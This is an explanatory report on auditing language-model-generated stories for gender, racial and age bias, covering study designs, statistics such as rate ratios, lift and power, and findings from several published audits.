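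The researchers checked whether something else could explain the fall in the models' accuracy. The share of fiction written by women dropped from about half in 1850 to about a quarter in 1950, but that should have made gender easier to guess, because men describe male and female characters more differently than women do. BookNLP could also have become worse at labelling gender in later books, which would have made the models less accurate, but the researchers checked 525 characters by hand and found no such decline after the eighteenth century.

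Over those 170 years, descriptions of men and women converged most in words for thought and feeling. Nineteenth-century writers gave hearts, minds, spirits, tears, sighs and smiles mostly to women. They gave houses and countries more to men, and chambers and apartments within the house more to women. These differences faded, and by the late twentieth century "house" was used slightly more often with women. Meanwhile, new differences appeared. In mid-twentieth-century fiction, women smiled and laughed while men grinned and chuckled. Hair became one of the strongest signs of a female character, and men were often described putting things in their pockets.

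While descriptions were becoming less gendered, the share of descriptive words devoted to women fell from the mid-nineteenth century until about 1960. In books by men, women received only a quarter to a third of these words, and this changed little over two centuries. An audit that measured only how a model describes women could therefore show progress even if the model was writing about fewer women.

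With this method, researchers don't have to decide in advance which words matter. But a model's accuracy doesn't show whether the differences it finds are harmful. A model can separate male from female characters just as well by "grin" and "smile" as by "command" and "obey", so researchers still have to check which words it uses.

### Roles and morals

None of these methods records what part a character plays in the plot. The ferryman could be Mira's rescuer or her kidnapper, and the five sentences about him would stay the same. The Russian folklorist Vladimir Propp addressed this problem by describing folktales as a fixed sequence of 31 functions, or kinds of event, such as the hero leaving home or the defeat of the villain. A tale can leave some functions out, but the rest keep their order. The scheme is so mechanical that the linguist Joseph Grimes built a story generator on it in about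 1960. According to Liu and colleagues, his program picked some of the 31 functions at random, put them in order and filled in ready-made sentences in English or Spanish.

Propp also observed that each type of character has its own sphere of action, such as villainy for the villain. Most novels don't follow his sequence, but Stuhler drew on the idea of spheres to sort common verbs into five groups (physical action, communication, perception and thought, emotion, and villainy) and measured the agency gap between men and women in each. Men led by up to 19 points in physical action in the mid-nineteenth century, or about three acts by men for every two by women. Their lead in villainous acts, such as killing and abusing, was almost as large around 2000 as it had been 150 years earlier. Women had equal or slightly more agency in emotion until the 1940s. The gap can therefore be only a few points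 overall but much larger in physical action or villainy.

Morals are even harder to find by counting words. Word lists for folktales have put "father", "emperor" and "servant" among the top words for authority, but these may simply be common characters. *Probing Narrative Morals* (Mitran, Wu and Piper, 2025) replaced the list with a questionnaire about what the main character does. Its 16 items include whether the character's actions show care for others, involve cheating or lying, or exhibit loyalty to a family member. They cover the five concerns of moral foundations theory, a psychological account of moral judgement: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Answers range from 1 (not at all relevant) to 5 (extremely relevant). A separate question asks whether the story presents the character as a villain, a hero or something in between, because a story can celebrate a character who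 does wrong, such as a thief.

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, identified the main character in each of 2,697 folktales from 55 countries and answered the questions. To check its answers, five students trained in literary studies answered the same questions for 50 of the tales. The students agreed only moderately with each other (an alpha of 0.44). The model's ratings had an average correlation of 0.59 with the students' averaged ratings, compared with 0.52 between pairs of students. This comparison slightly favors the model, because the average of five students' ratings is less noisy than one student's ratings. The model did well on heroes and villains (0.83) and care (0.65) but poorly on purity (0.36) and authority (0.32).

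The larger model also rated moral content higher than the students did, by about a third of a point on the five-point scale. A smaller model, Gemma 2, rated it almost a full point higher than the students did. Mitran and colleagues subtracted the average excess for each moral concern before analysing the results. This corrects averages across many stories but not the ratings of individual stories.

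After the correction, 54.6% of main characters came out as positive and 26.0% as neutral. This is a modest lean towards heroes, but the researchers found no consistent lean towards good conduct across the five moral concerns. Regions differed from the worldwide average in about a third of the comparisons, but the English translations and the choice of tales make it risky to draw strong conclusions about any one region.

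The questionnaire may also not distinguish well between different moral values. Characters rated high for care were usually rated high for fairness and loyalty too, so much of the variation was between good and bad characters. Mitran and colleagues suggest that folktales may really divide characters this way, or that they may contain so few events that several questions end up being about the same one. The second possibility is a concern for generated stories, many of which are much shorter than the folktales in the collection, which average 1,916 words.

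### From novels to generated stories

Lucy and Bamman (2021), in *Gender and Representation Bias in GPT-3 Generated Stories*, were among the first to apply these methods to a language model. They took ten sentences about each of 2,154 main characters from 402 contemporary English-language books and had GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, continue each sentence five times, which produced more than 100,000 stories. As a baseline, they used the text that followed each sentence in the original book.

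The opening sentences did not contain "he" or "she", so GPT-3 sometimes made the same character a man in one story and a woman in another. A sentence from a Mahasweta Devi book begins "Douloti understood some", and GPT-3 continued it once with "he" and once with "she". Lucy and Bamman collected such cases into a set of 7,334 matched stories. Any difference between the men and the women in this set had to come from GPT-3, since the openings were identical.

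To compare content, the researchers used topic modelling, which finds groups of words that tend to occur together. Stories about women had more about family, feelings and appearance, and stories about men had more about politics, war and machines. The books had much the same pattern, with a correlation of 0.84 between the two sets of differences. The topic of family took up 1.4 percentage points more of the stories about women in the full set, but only 0.7 points more in the matched set. About half of the original gap therefore came from the sentences the researchers gave the model, and an auditor who didn't match the stories would have attributed all of it to the model.

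Lucy and Bamman also scored characters' power by whether the words attached to them were closer in meaning to a list of strong words or a list of weak ones. GPT-3's women scored lower than its men, as women did in the books. Prompting with a sentence in which the character was the subject of a high-power verb did little to raise women's scores, which stayed below the average man's. Prompts with verbs of thinking, such as "interpret", did make characters more intellectual. GPT-3 only continued text and had no training in following instructions, so these results are now of historical interest, but later audits kept much of the design.

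Some of these methods work poorly on generated stories, including those that infer a character's gender from pronouns. Of the 734,560 characters in Lucy and Bamman's texts, 48.3% had no pronouns attached, so the researchers had to rely on titles and American birth records, which are little help with names from other countries.

Short stories cause more trouble because they contain few actions to count. GPT-3's stories could run to 1,800 tokens, or perhaps 1,300 words, but many audits use much shorter ones. Stuhler's figures imply about 96 counted actions between men and women per book. If a typical novel has 80,000 words, that is roughly one action per 800 words, so a 150-word story with the same density would usually have none. Short stories are probably denser than novels, but two characters will rarely exchange the five actions Stuhler requires in 150 words. Even when they do, as in the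 story written for Mira and Tom, the score is crude, because five actions can't be split equally between two characters and a single misread verb shifts the score by 40 points.

The description method has the same problem. Underwood and colleagues had about 54 words for a typical character, while Mira has five in the invented story, one of which comes from what Tom does to her.

An auditor can get around this by pooling, for example by adding up every action between men and women across a thousand stories instead of scoring each pair. That means dropping the five-action minimum, which Stuhler adopted partly because software can infer gender more reliably for characters who reappear often. A pooled count would include many characters who appear only once, by first name, and are never referred to by a pronoun.

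## How is an audit of generated stories designed, and how many stories does it need?

Unlike GPT-3, newer models follow instructions, so auditors write the requests themselves and have to decide how much each one should specify.

### Three designs

An auditor can find out which characters a model writes by default by leaving their identity open in the prompt. Sojib and colleagues did this in a third of their stories, requesting 500 words on a topic such as online banking "for a person" and recording the hero's age. This design reveals little about how a model portrays the kinds of people it rarely writes about. Only 15 of these 198 stories had a hero aged 60 or over, too few to study how models portray older people.

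Matched prompts avoid this problem by naming the group. Sojib and colleagues ended their other prompts with "an older adult" or "a younger adult", and Muthukumarana and colleagues changed only the gender of the child who would hear the story. If the two sets of stories differ by more than chance would produce, the changed words caused the difference. Those words may still be ambiguous. "For an older adult" could describe the reader instead of the hero, and a bedtime story for a son may be about a girl. Comparing only two groups also doesn't show which group's stories differ from the model's usual ones, so it helps to add a prompt that names neither group.

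The last design fixes one attribute of the hero and records which others the model adds. *StereoTales* combined 79 attribute values, such as "widowed" or "Buddhist", with 36 scenarios, such as playing chess or going to jail, and sent each of the 2,844 resulting prompts once to each model in each language. Three language models then read every story and recorded 19 attributes of the hero by majority vote. An auditor can use this design to find associations that nobody suspected, but not to explain them. For example, the English stories contained harmful associations with Christian heroes. The researchers think the models often imagined these heroes as working-class Latin American immigrants, in which case the stereotypes were about immigrants rather than Christians.

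A single audit can combine designs. For *CroCoSyn*, Escouflaire (2026) generated 25,920 film synopses with two small models, one for every combination of ten settings. One setting made the protagonist male, female or unspecified, so a third of the synopses show defaults and the rest form matched sets. Researchers can use the collection to estimate the average effect of any setting, but not how much two synopses from the same prompt would differ, because each combination has only one synopsis.

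### Wording, length, temperature and failures

StereoTales tested three versions of its prompt. Forbidding stereotypical depictions reduced the number of associations, while encouraging diverse and inclusive characters made little difference. Ordinary words in a prompt can also steer a model more than an auditor intends. In the study by Sojib and colleagues, "younger" heroes had a median age of 23 and "older" ones 72, so the study compared young adults with people of retirement age and provides little evidence about the ages in between.

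The requested length determines how much text there is to measure, but models don't always keep to it. Muthukumarana and colleagues asked for 100 to 200 words and accepted 80 to 220. If a story fell outside that range, their software prompted the model again, up to three times, and stated the length of its last attempt in the new prompt. Retrying keeps lengths comparable, but some stories then come from a slightly different prompt.

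The temperature setting can change the average result as well as the variety of the stories. Suppose a model makes the hero a man with probability 0.55 in stories about saving money, 0.6 in stories about a new job, 0.7 in stories about a broken boiler and 0.3 in stories about making friends. Across the four topics, 54% of heroes are men. At temperature zero the model always takes the more likely option, so the heroes are all men in three topics and all women in the fourth, and the share of men rises to 75%. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises researchers not to lower the temperature to reduce noise unless they want to study the model at the lower setting.

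Some requests produce no usable story. Muthukumarana and colleagues planned 67,200 stories and removed 4,327 records that were empty, too short, refusals or software errors. They kept a matched set only if it had at least one usable story for each gender, and they left one small model out of their summaries because it produced too few usable stories. Removing failed records can bias a comparison if some groups lose more stories than others. Suppose a model refuses 20 of 100 requests for a story about an immigrant who is arrested and none of the matching requests about a citizen. The 20 missing stories might have been the most hostile ones, and the remaining 80 would then make the model look fairer than it is. Auditors should therefore report failures separately for each group.

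### What happens when a prompt gains one trait

A study of children's stories shows how much a small addition to a prompt can matter. Masoudian, Escobedo and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Gender Bias in LLM-Generated Stories via Psychological Stereotypes*, collected 148,082 stories from five models. Their basic prompt asked for one or two paragraphs in words that a three-year-old would understand. In other prompts, they added one, two or six items from a list of 28, made up of 25 traits (such as caring, reckless or gossiping) and three kinds of ending. They classed 12 of the items as stereotypically female, 12 as stereotypically male and 4 as neither, based on psychological research.

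They counted the gendered words, including names, in each story using a list of 14,255 such words, then subtracted the female share from the male share. A gap of 0 means equal shares, and 1 means all the gendered words are male.

| Model | No trait | One | Two | Six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.432 | 0.283 | 0.261 | 0.286 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.468 | 0.281 | 0.295 | 0.370 |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 0.386 | 0.150 | 0.095 | 0.176 |
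| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0.426 | 0.234 | 0.143 | 0.173 |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | −0.057 | 0.175 | 0.021 | 0.063 |

With one trait in the prompt, the male share of GPT-4o's gendered words fell from about 72% to 64%. Three of the other models also became more balanced. The smallest model, which wrote the worst stories, went from nearly even to mostly male.

With almost any trait in the prompt, most models' stories were more balanced. The smaller gap could come from the trait, from the sentence "The story should be about humans", or from both, because every prompt with a trait included that sentence and the basic prompt did not. Without the sentence, a model may write about a bear or a rabbit, and models tend to make such animals male, according to a study that Sojib and colleagues cite. A prompt with the sentence but no trait would have separated the two effects.

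Comparisons between traits avoid this problem, because every prompt with a trait contained the sentence. In all five models, stories prompted with male-typed traits had more male words than those prompted with female-typed traits. Individual traits did not always follow this pattern. Masoudian and colleagues class both recklessness and assertiveness as male, but 95% of GPT-4o's stories prompted with "reckless" leaned further towards male words than its average story without a trait, compared with only 31% of those prompted with "assertiveness".

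The size of these effects is less certain. For the 70B model, the published shifts for male and female traits match its overall gap of 0.150 only if nearly every story with a neutral item contained only female words. The overall gap also depends on which items the researchers listed, since more items like "reckless" and fewer like "caring" would have raised it.

### Rate ratios

Auditors have to adjust for length when they compare how often something occurs in two sets of stories. Suppose the stories for daughters contain 640 agency words in 20,000 words of text, and the stories for sons contain 900 in 25,000. The sons' stories have 41% more agency words, but they are also longer. The rates are 32 per thousand words for daughters and 36 for sons. The rate ratio is 36/32 = 1.125, so the rate is 12.5% higher for sons.

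Auditors often report the natural logarithm of the ratio, here 0.118, because it treats both directions equally. If one model uses a word twice as often for sons and another uses it half as often, the ratios are 2 and 0.5. Their average of 1.25 wrongly suggests a lean towards sons, whereas their logarithms, 0.693 and −0.693, average zero. For small differences, the logarithm is also close to the percentage difference. Muthukumarana and colleagues report 0.082 for agency words, meaning these words were 8.5% more frequent in sons' stories.

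A large percentage difference can come from very few words. In the same study, career words were 112% more frequent in sons' stories, but they appeared only 320 times in more than 62,000 stories.

### Lift

When an audit records attributes of a story instead of its words, a contingency table shows how often those attributes occur together. For example, if the prompt sets the hero's job and a reader records whether the hero tells a lie, the table shows how many heroes in each job lie.

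| Job in the prompt | Lies | Does not lie | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banker | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Farmer | 6 | 94 | 100 |
| Nurse | 4 | 96 | 100 |
| Teacher | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| All | 50 | 350 | 400 |

Lift is the rate of lying among bankers divided by the rate among all heroes, or 30% / 12.5% = 2.4. If jobs and lying were unrelated, the chance of bankers telling 30 or more of the 50 lies would be less than one in a million.

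Lift needs such a test alongside it because it can be high by chance. If only one hero in the 400 stories kept a parrot, and that hero was a banker, bankers would have a lift of 4 for parrots. Lift also has a maximum that depends on how the prompts are divided. When they split evenly between two values, such as urban and rural, lift can't exceed 2, even if every case falls on one side, but an even split among eleven regions allows a lift of 11. StereoTales kept only associations with a lift of at least 2, so its rule is far stricter for some attributes than for others.

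Gaps in the records can also distort lift. If the coders recorded "unknown" for every hero who was not transgender, transgender heroes would dominate the remaining records and their lifts would be misleading. A check of 30 stories found no such imbalance, but it covered only English and French.

### Testing many pairs at once

A test at the 5% level gives a false alarm up to one time in twenty when there is no real effect. The 79 values in StereoTales form 5,774 pairs of a fixed value and a recorded value from another attribute. Testing all these pairs for one model could therefore produce nearly 290 false alarms, even if no attributes were related.

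Corrections for multiple testing set stricter limits. Suppose an audit tests five pairs and gets the p-values below, where a p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there is no real association.

| p-value | Holm's limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 0.011 | 0.0125 | 0.020 |
| 0.020 | 0.0167 | 0.030 |
| 0.045 | 0.025 | 0.040 |
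| 0.300 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

Without correction, four of the five pass. Holm's method divides 0.05 by the number of tests not yet passed and stops at the first failure, which leaves two. This keeps the chance of any false alarm to 5%. The Benjamini–Hochberg method multiplies 0.05 by the p-value's rank and divides by the number of tests, which leaves three. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the accepted findings, so it suits a broad search in which a few mistakes are tolerable. Muthukumarana and colleagues used Holm's method on their word categories. For individual pairs, StereoTales used a stricter variant of Benjamini–Hochberg that works however the tests depend on one another.

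A correction for multiple comparisons should cover every comparison the auditor made, including those left out of the paper. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, shows why, using a published ranking of nine models on an exam-style test. Three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models were no longer significant after correction for all 36 possible pairs.

### How many independent stories

In the study by Sojib and colleagues, 46% of older heroes solved the story's central problem, compared with 57% of younger ones. An auditor planning a study can calculate how many stories it would take to detect such a difference. The usual targets are a 5% significance level and 80% power, which is the chance of detecting a difference that really exists. The number of stories needed in each group is:

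n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

p₁ and p₂ are the two shares, and 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the power. For shares of 0.46 and 0.57, n is 7.85 × 0.4935 / 0.0121, or about 320. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, small differences take many stories to detect.

| Shares to tell apart | Stories per group |
|---|---|
| 40% and 60% | 95 |
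| 46% and 57% | 320 |
| 45% and 55% | 390 |
| 47.5% and 52.5% | 1,570 |
| 49% and 51% | 9,800 |

An audit needs even more stories if it makes many comparisons. If the comparison of 46% with 57% were one of twelve and had to meet the strictest significance threshold in Holm's correction, the audit would need about 560 stories per group instead of 320.

Sojib and colleagues reported no statistically significant difference between stories with older and younger heroes. They had 198 stories per group, which would have given about 60% power if all the stories had been independent. With so little power, the result leaves open whether the models treat older and younger heroes differently.

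### Why replicates count for less

Sojib and colleagues generated three stories from each prompt and kept each set of three together in their analysis. The difference would have been significant, with a p-value of about 0.03, in an ordinary test that treated those 396 stories as independent.

Stories from the same prompt tend to resemble one another. If a prompt about online banking leads a model to a grandson who fixes everything, it will probably do so again, and the second story adds little. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives the standard correction, the design effect:

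design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of stories per prompt, and ρ is the correlation between stories from the same prompt. ρ is 0 if those stories are no more alike than stories from different prompts, and 1 if they always agree on what the audit measures. The effective sample size is the number of stories divided by the design effect. With three stories per prompt and a ρ of 0.5, the design effect is 2, so 198 stories are equivalent to 99 independent ones, and an audit would need 640 to match 320 independent ones. One prompt is never equivalent to more than 1/ρ independent stories, or two in this example, however many stories an auditor generates from it.

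The benefit shrinks quickly in an example from Miller, which assumes that a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, making ρ one third. A second answer to every question reduces the variance of the average score by a third, four answers reduce it by half, and no number of answers can reduce it by more than two thirds. In an audit with the same spread, six stories from each of 100 prompts would give only as much precision as 225 stories that each came from a different prompt.

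Resampling can account for the grouping of stories by prompt. The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by drawing from the data at random, with repetition, thousands of times and recalculating the result each time. Suppose an audit has four prompts with three stories each. The hero solves the problem in all six stories from two of the prompts and in none of the six from the others. Drawing individual stories treats the data as twelve independent results and gives a standard error of 14 percentage points. Drawing whole prompts treats the data as four independent results and gives 25 points, which is more accurate because stories from the same prompt all had the same outcome, so the replicates added no information. Analysing replicates as if they were independent is a common mistake, which *GYROval* calls "sacrificial pseudoreplication", a term it takes from the ecologist Stuart Hurlbert. In tests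 of reading comprehension, where several questions share one passage, Miller found that the correct standard error could be three times the one calculated as if the questions were independent.

Replicates still help by showing how much a model's output varies on one prompt, and they can expose a fragile result. Muthukumarana and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 used agency words slightly more often for sons in some of their five rounds of generation and slightly less often in others, so a single round could have supported either conclusion. When a claim concerns only one prompt, each replicate also counts as a separate observation. Masoudian and colleagues used the same prompt to generate all 28,668 of their stories without a trait. Those stories measure the balance for that prompt very precisely, but they provide only one prompt's worth of evidence about children's stories in general.

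Matching prompts by topic can reduce the number of stories needed. Some topics lead to helpless heroes of any age, so comparing older and younger heroes within each topic removes that source of variation. In one of Miller's examples, comparing two models question by question instead of by their overall scores reduces the variance by a third.

Models can be clusters too. Gemini named 64 of its 66 older heroes Arthur, so those 66 stories provide little more information about names than one story would. Three models are also a small sample of all models, however many stories each writes. According to *GYROval*, standard corrections for clustering need about 50 clusters to work well. With only 11 to 20 models, a test meant to give false alarms 5% of the time gives them 8% to 12% of the time.

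### Control and realism

A fixed template makes it easy to trace a difference to one changed detail, but the result applies only to that template. Muthukumarana and colleagues collected all their bedtime stories with prompts that mentioned the family's "rich culture" in a named country. The prompts for daughters and sons both include the phrase, so the comparison between them is still fair. But the phrase could make families and traditions more common in both sets than in stories parents normally request, and could make the difference between the sets larger or smaller.

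StereoTales uses less realistic prompts. Its template asks for a story that reveals "many details about the character's socio-economic background" and suggests religion, politics and housing, among others. People who want a story about a chess game rarely ask for such details. Because the instruction makes the model supply attributes it might otherwise leave out, the audit can show which attributes the model combines, but not how often readers would come across them.

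Auditors can recover some realism by using more varied requests. An auditor who wants 640 stories could write ten requests, each in two matched versions, and generate 32 stories from each version, or write 320 such pairs and generate one story from each version. With 320 pairs, a difference has to hold across many wordings and topics to be significant. Requests from real users, with one detail changed in each, would be better still. However, many of them already name the hero or continue a long conversation, and changing a grandmother into a grandson mid-plot alters much more than age.

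## Whom do models write about, and what roles do they give them?

When a prompt doesn't specify who the characters are, models write about some kinds of people far more often than others and give them different roles. Shieh, Vassel and colleagues measured both patterns in 500,000 stories in *Language Models Generate Widespread Intersectional Biases in Narratives*, the full account of the audit behind *Laissez-Faire Harms*. The paper is now mostly of historical interest because the models date from 2023 (ChatGPT 3.5, ChatGPT 4, Claude 2.0, Llama 2 and PaLM 2).

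The researchers chose fifty everyday situations in classrooms, workplaces and relationships and wrote two prompts for each. One asks for a story without a power difference, such as one about an American student who excels in science class. The other pairs someone in a higher position with someone in a lower one, such as the star student and a struggling classmate. Each model answered each of the 100 prompts 1,000 times, in 100 words or fewer.

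### How names stand in for race

The stories rarely state a character's race, and 91% of the responses use only first names, so the researchers inferred race from first names. They used records of 27.4 million Florida voters who had stated their race. In those records, 72.3% of voters named Maria are Latino, so each Maria in the stories counts as 0.723 of a Latino character, and the other groups share the remaining 0.277. The voter file has no separate category for Middle Eastern people or Pacific Islanders, so for these groups the researchers used Wikipedia to see which countries people with a given name come from.

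By this count, between 71% and 84% of characters in the neutral stories were White, depending on the model and the setting, compared with about 59% of the US population. The median representation ratio for White characters was 1.25 in classroom stories and 1.34 in workplace stories. For the other groups, it ranged from 0.22 to 0.66.

The method distorts these figures in several ways. For example, the voter file is 63.9% White, so a model that drew names from it at random would score about 1.08 instead of 1. This explains some of the excess, but not most of it.

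A second distortion makes the characters look more diverse than they were. If every character were called John, the method would count only 88% of them as White, because 12% of the Johns in the voter file are not White. A measured White share of 84% could therefore mean that nearly every character had a typically White name. But the method also misses some non-White characters. A Black doctor called James counts mostly as White unless the researchers happen to read his story.

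Names are almost useless for identifying Native American characters. Almost no name in the stories was more than 10% likely to belong to a Native American, which could mean that the models left Native Americans out or that their first names are common in other groups too. Florida also has an unusually old population and a large Cuban community, so names and race are linked differently there than in the country as a whole.

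### Who holds the higher position

The contrast between roles depends less on these problems, because the same names appear on both sides of the comparison. In classroom stories, Maria was the struggling student far more often than the star. These are the counts for some common names in the workplace stories:

| Name | Neutral prompt | Higher position | Lower position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarah | 8,731 | 6,822 | 5,193 |
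| John | 11,307 | 9,659 | 2,872 |
| Maria | 696 | 333 | 4,087 |
| Priya | 0 | 0 | 490 |
| Juan | 4 | 0 | 186 |
| Jamal | 1 | 1 | 154 |
| Ahmed | 0 | 0 | 46 |

Sarah is the most common of these names even in the lower position. Priya, Juan, Jamal and Ahmed stand out because they hardly appear in the other two columns. Priya never appeared in the neutral workplace stories. In the workplace stories with a power difference, she was always in the lower position, for example as the junior colleague or the client. But in the classroom stories, Priya was the star 52 times and the struggling student 21 times, all in stories by PaLM 2.

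Race and gender also interact. Women were more often the star student, while men more often held the higher position at work. Asian women had a subordination ratio of 0.45 in classroom stories, so they were about twice as likely to be the star as the struggling student, but their ratio in workplace stories was 3.75. Asian men had a ratio of 7.70 in classroom stories and close to 1 in workplace stories. An average for all Asian characters, or for all women, would hide most of these differences.

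Shieh and colleagues describe some groups as hundreds or thousands of times more likely to appear in the lower position, including a ratio of 1,308.6 for Latino men in Claude 2.0's classroom stories. Ratios this large can change greatly with a few stories. Across all five models, Juan was the struggling student 2,213 times and the star 12 times, a ratio of about 184. If he had been the star only twice, the ratio would have been about 1,100, although the stories as a whole would have been much the same. The direction of the disparity is more certain than its size. Asian, Black, Latino and Middle Eastern characters were more common in the lower position in 104 of 120 combinations of model, setting, race and gender, compared with one of 30 for White characters.

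The wording of the prompts may also have widened the gap. In the researchers' examples, "American" describes only the character in the higher position, such as a doctor treating a patient or a software developer mentoring a new employee. The neutral stories suggest that these models gave "American" characters mostly White names. The prompts don't specify the second character's nationality, so the models were freer to make that person a foreigner. PaLM 2, for example, made the new employee an Indian woman named Priya, and the developer, John, helps her adjust to American work culture. A prompt about two American colleagues would show how much of the gap comes from the difference in power and how much from the word "American".

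The researchers also read samples of the stories. In one by Claude 2.0, a social worker named Sara arranges groceries, free summer meals for the children and a payment plan for Jamal, an unemployed father of three who does nothing for himself. The prompt asked for a client in need, so any client would have been in trouble. The skew is in which characters get the lower position. Characters named Jamal held it in 154 of the 156 workplace stories in which they appeared. Characters described as Native American held the higher position in only 19 stories, and in 18 of those they taught someone an old craft or pastime, such as making dreamcatchers. In 12 of the 13 stories with an Inuit character, that character was a sick patient.

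Fewer than 3% of the neutral stories about romance featured a couple other than a man and a woman. Among the 14,282 stories about heterosexual couples in which one partner had more money, the man was in the stronger position in 9,483 (66%). In all 32 stories about money in which one partner was a non-binary character called Alex, Alex depended on the other partner.

All the prompts were in English and set in the United States. Two of the same researchers have since worked on a study of nationality, *Representational Harms in LLM-Generated Narratives Against Global Majority Nationalities* (Nguyen, Suresh and colleagues, 2026). It found similar patterns, according to Sojib and colleagues.

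### The missing middle-aged hero

Age has received much less attention than race or gender. In November 2026, Sojib and colleagues published an audit of 594 stories by Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 and Llama 3.1 70B, an older model from Meta. The stories cover 22 topics, including debt repayment, making friends, civic duty and social media. A third of the stories came from prompts that did not specify the hero's age.

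The median age of the heroes in those 198 stories was 30, and half of the heroes were between 27 and 34. Only 6%, about a dozen, were aged 40 to 59. All fifteen heroes aged 60 or over were in Gemini's stories, and none were in the 132 stories about everyday life by GPT-5 and Llama. The median age varied somewhat by topic; it was 26 in stories about career growth and 38 in stories about new technology.

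Only 24% of these stories state the hero's age. For the rest, a machine coder (Claude Opus 5.5) estimated it from clues such as career stage or children. The median was also 30 in the stories that state an age, which suggests that the result isn't just due to a bias toward 30 in the coder's estimates.

The researchers also used a check that does not depend on age estimates. They had an embedding model turn each story into a list of numbers that represents its content, so that similar stories get similar lists. They compared each story with no stated age to the stories that the same language model had written on the same topic for younger and for older adults. The stories with no stated age were closer to those for younger adults on 21 of the 22 topics, all except current politics.

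Middle-aged heroes remained rare even when prompts named an age. In stories for older adults, just 2% of heroes were between 40 and 59.

### Help, and who solves the problem

Someone younger gave the hero substantial help in about 55% of the stories for older adults, while someone older did so in about 30% of the stories for younger adults. The difference went in the same direction in all three models.

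Part of the difference arises because nearly every working adult is younger than a hero of 72, so even a fifty-year-old bank clerk counts as younger help. A hero of 23 can easily get help from people of the same age, and in these stories about 30% did, compared with 8% of older heroes. Added together, the figures for help are about 60% for younger heroes and 63% for older ones. The stories therefore portray older people as needing little more help than the young, but as getting it from grandchildren and other younger people instead of from friends. GPT-5 wrote no stories in which someone of the same age helped an older hero.

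The models differed more on whether heroes solved the story's central problem themselves:

| Age in the prompt | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5 | Llama 3.1 70B | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger | 58% | 48% | 64% | 57% |
| None | 68% | 59% | 76% | 68% |
| Older | 58% | 47% | 33% | 46% |

The overall gap between younger and older heroes was not statistically significant. It came entirely from Llama, which had a 31-point gap, while the two newer models showed no such gap. Newer models may have less of this bias, but three models are too few to tell.

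In all three models, heroes solved their own problems most often when the prompt named no age (the middle row). The phrase "for a younger adult" may lead a model to write about a beginner who needs a mentor. If so, younger heroes are a poor standard for judging how capable the older ones are. Older heroes were less self-reliant than heroes whose age the prompt left open, by 10 to 12 points in the newer models and by 43 in Llama. Sojib and colleagues did not test those differences.

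### Benevolent ageism

Hostile ageism means treating older people as a burden. Benevolent ageism means treating them warmly but assuming they are less capable and need protection, so others help them unasked or make decisions for them. In one of Gemini's stories, a daughter decides to renovate her father's longtime home and tells him, "It's for your safety, Dad." In another, an automated refrigerator locks an older hero's protein drawer for the hero's own protection.

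Many bias tests score the tone of a text, for example by counting positive and negative words or by looking for insults. Descriptions of a loving daughter or a concern for safety would score well. So would "Despite her age, Margaret was eager to make a change", the sentence from a Llama story that gave the study its title. It praises Margaret, but the praise only makes sense if the reader expects women of her age to be reluctant. An audit has to record who makes the decisions and what is presented as surprising in the story to detect this.

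The evidence for benevolent ageism comes from close reading, and the researchers do not report how common it was. For most topics, they read one story from each model for each age group. Their examples of someone else taking control all come from stories about automated systems, which are likely to have plots about machines that interfere. Claude Opus 5.5 also rated every hero's warmth and competence on a seven-point scale. Benevolent ageism would appear as high warmth combined with low competence, but the paper does not analyse those ratings. Nobody checked Claude's other judgements against those of human readers.

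### What 23 models associate with whom

*StereoTales*, published in May 2026, covers far more models and kinds of people, but it records only the hero of each story. It therefore cannot show whether newer models still give Maria and Juan the lower position. Each prompt fixes one attribute of the hero and leaves the rest to the model. The researchers tested 23 models in English, French, Spanish, Italian, Portuguese, Dutch, Ukrainian, Arabic, Hindi and Chinese. Native speakers translated the prompts by hand.

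Three small models (GPT-5 nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite) coded each of the roughly 650,000 stories. For each of the 19 attributes, they picked a value from a fixed list or answered "unknown". The researchers recorded the majority answer, or "unknown" if no two coders agreed. The instructions allowed the coders to infer that a hero who reads a book is literate, but not to infer one attribute from another, for instance that a hero of seventy is retired. Without that rule, the coders' own stereotypes could have produced the associations the study was looking for.

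The researchers checked the coding by labelling 30 English and French stories themselves. The coders agreed with them 86.5% of the time, answered "unknown" where the researchers found an answer 8.7% of the time, and gave a different answer 4.8% of the time. Errors were more common for immigration status and field of work, where the coders contradicted the researchers in four of the 30 stories. The check is thin because it covers few stories and only two of the audit's ten languages. Two of the three coders were also among the 23 models in the audit, so they coded some of their own stories.

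1,580 associations passed the tests for significance and lift. Most are unremarkable, such as the link between old age and retirement. But all 23 models gave non-binary heroes jobs in the arts unusually often. When the prompt fixed the hero's job as business, finance or law, 12 of the models made the hero Jewish unusually often. One of those 12, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 99.7% on the short-answer test BBQ.

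Larger models produced about as many harmful associations as smaller ones. Between a fifth and a quarter of these associations appeared in at least half of the models. The researchers suggest that models inherit them from similar training data, which is plausible, but they did not examine any training data.

### Which associations people find harmful

The researchers recruited 247 people in the United Kingdom to judge which associations were harmful. Each person judged 50 associations, so each association received about eight ratings. The raters read statements such as "when education is basic, political orientation is conservative more often than for other groups", without seeing any stories, and rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that the association reinforces a harmful stereotype. In a separate question, they judged whether the pattern is common in real life. The researchers counted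 an association as harmful if its median rating was at least 4.

By this standard, 15% of the associations were harmful. Each model produced between 20 (MiniMax M2.5) and 45 (Gemini 3 Flash) harmful associations and about 200 others.

Raters thought that the link between finance and being Jewish was harmful and not common in reality. They also rated two patterns as harmful that they thought were common: unemployed heroes who are homeless, and heroes in poor health who have a disability. Avoiding the link to finance only means dropping a false stereotype, but avoiding the other two patterns would make the characters' lives less like real ones. Whether fiction should do that depends on the baseline.

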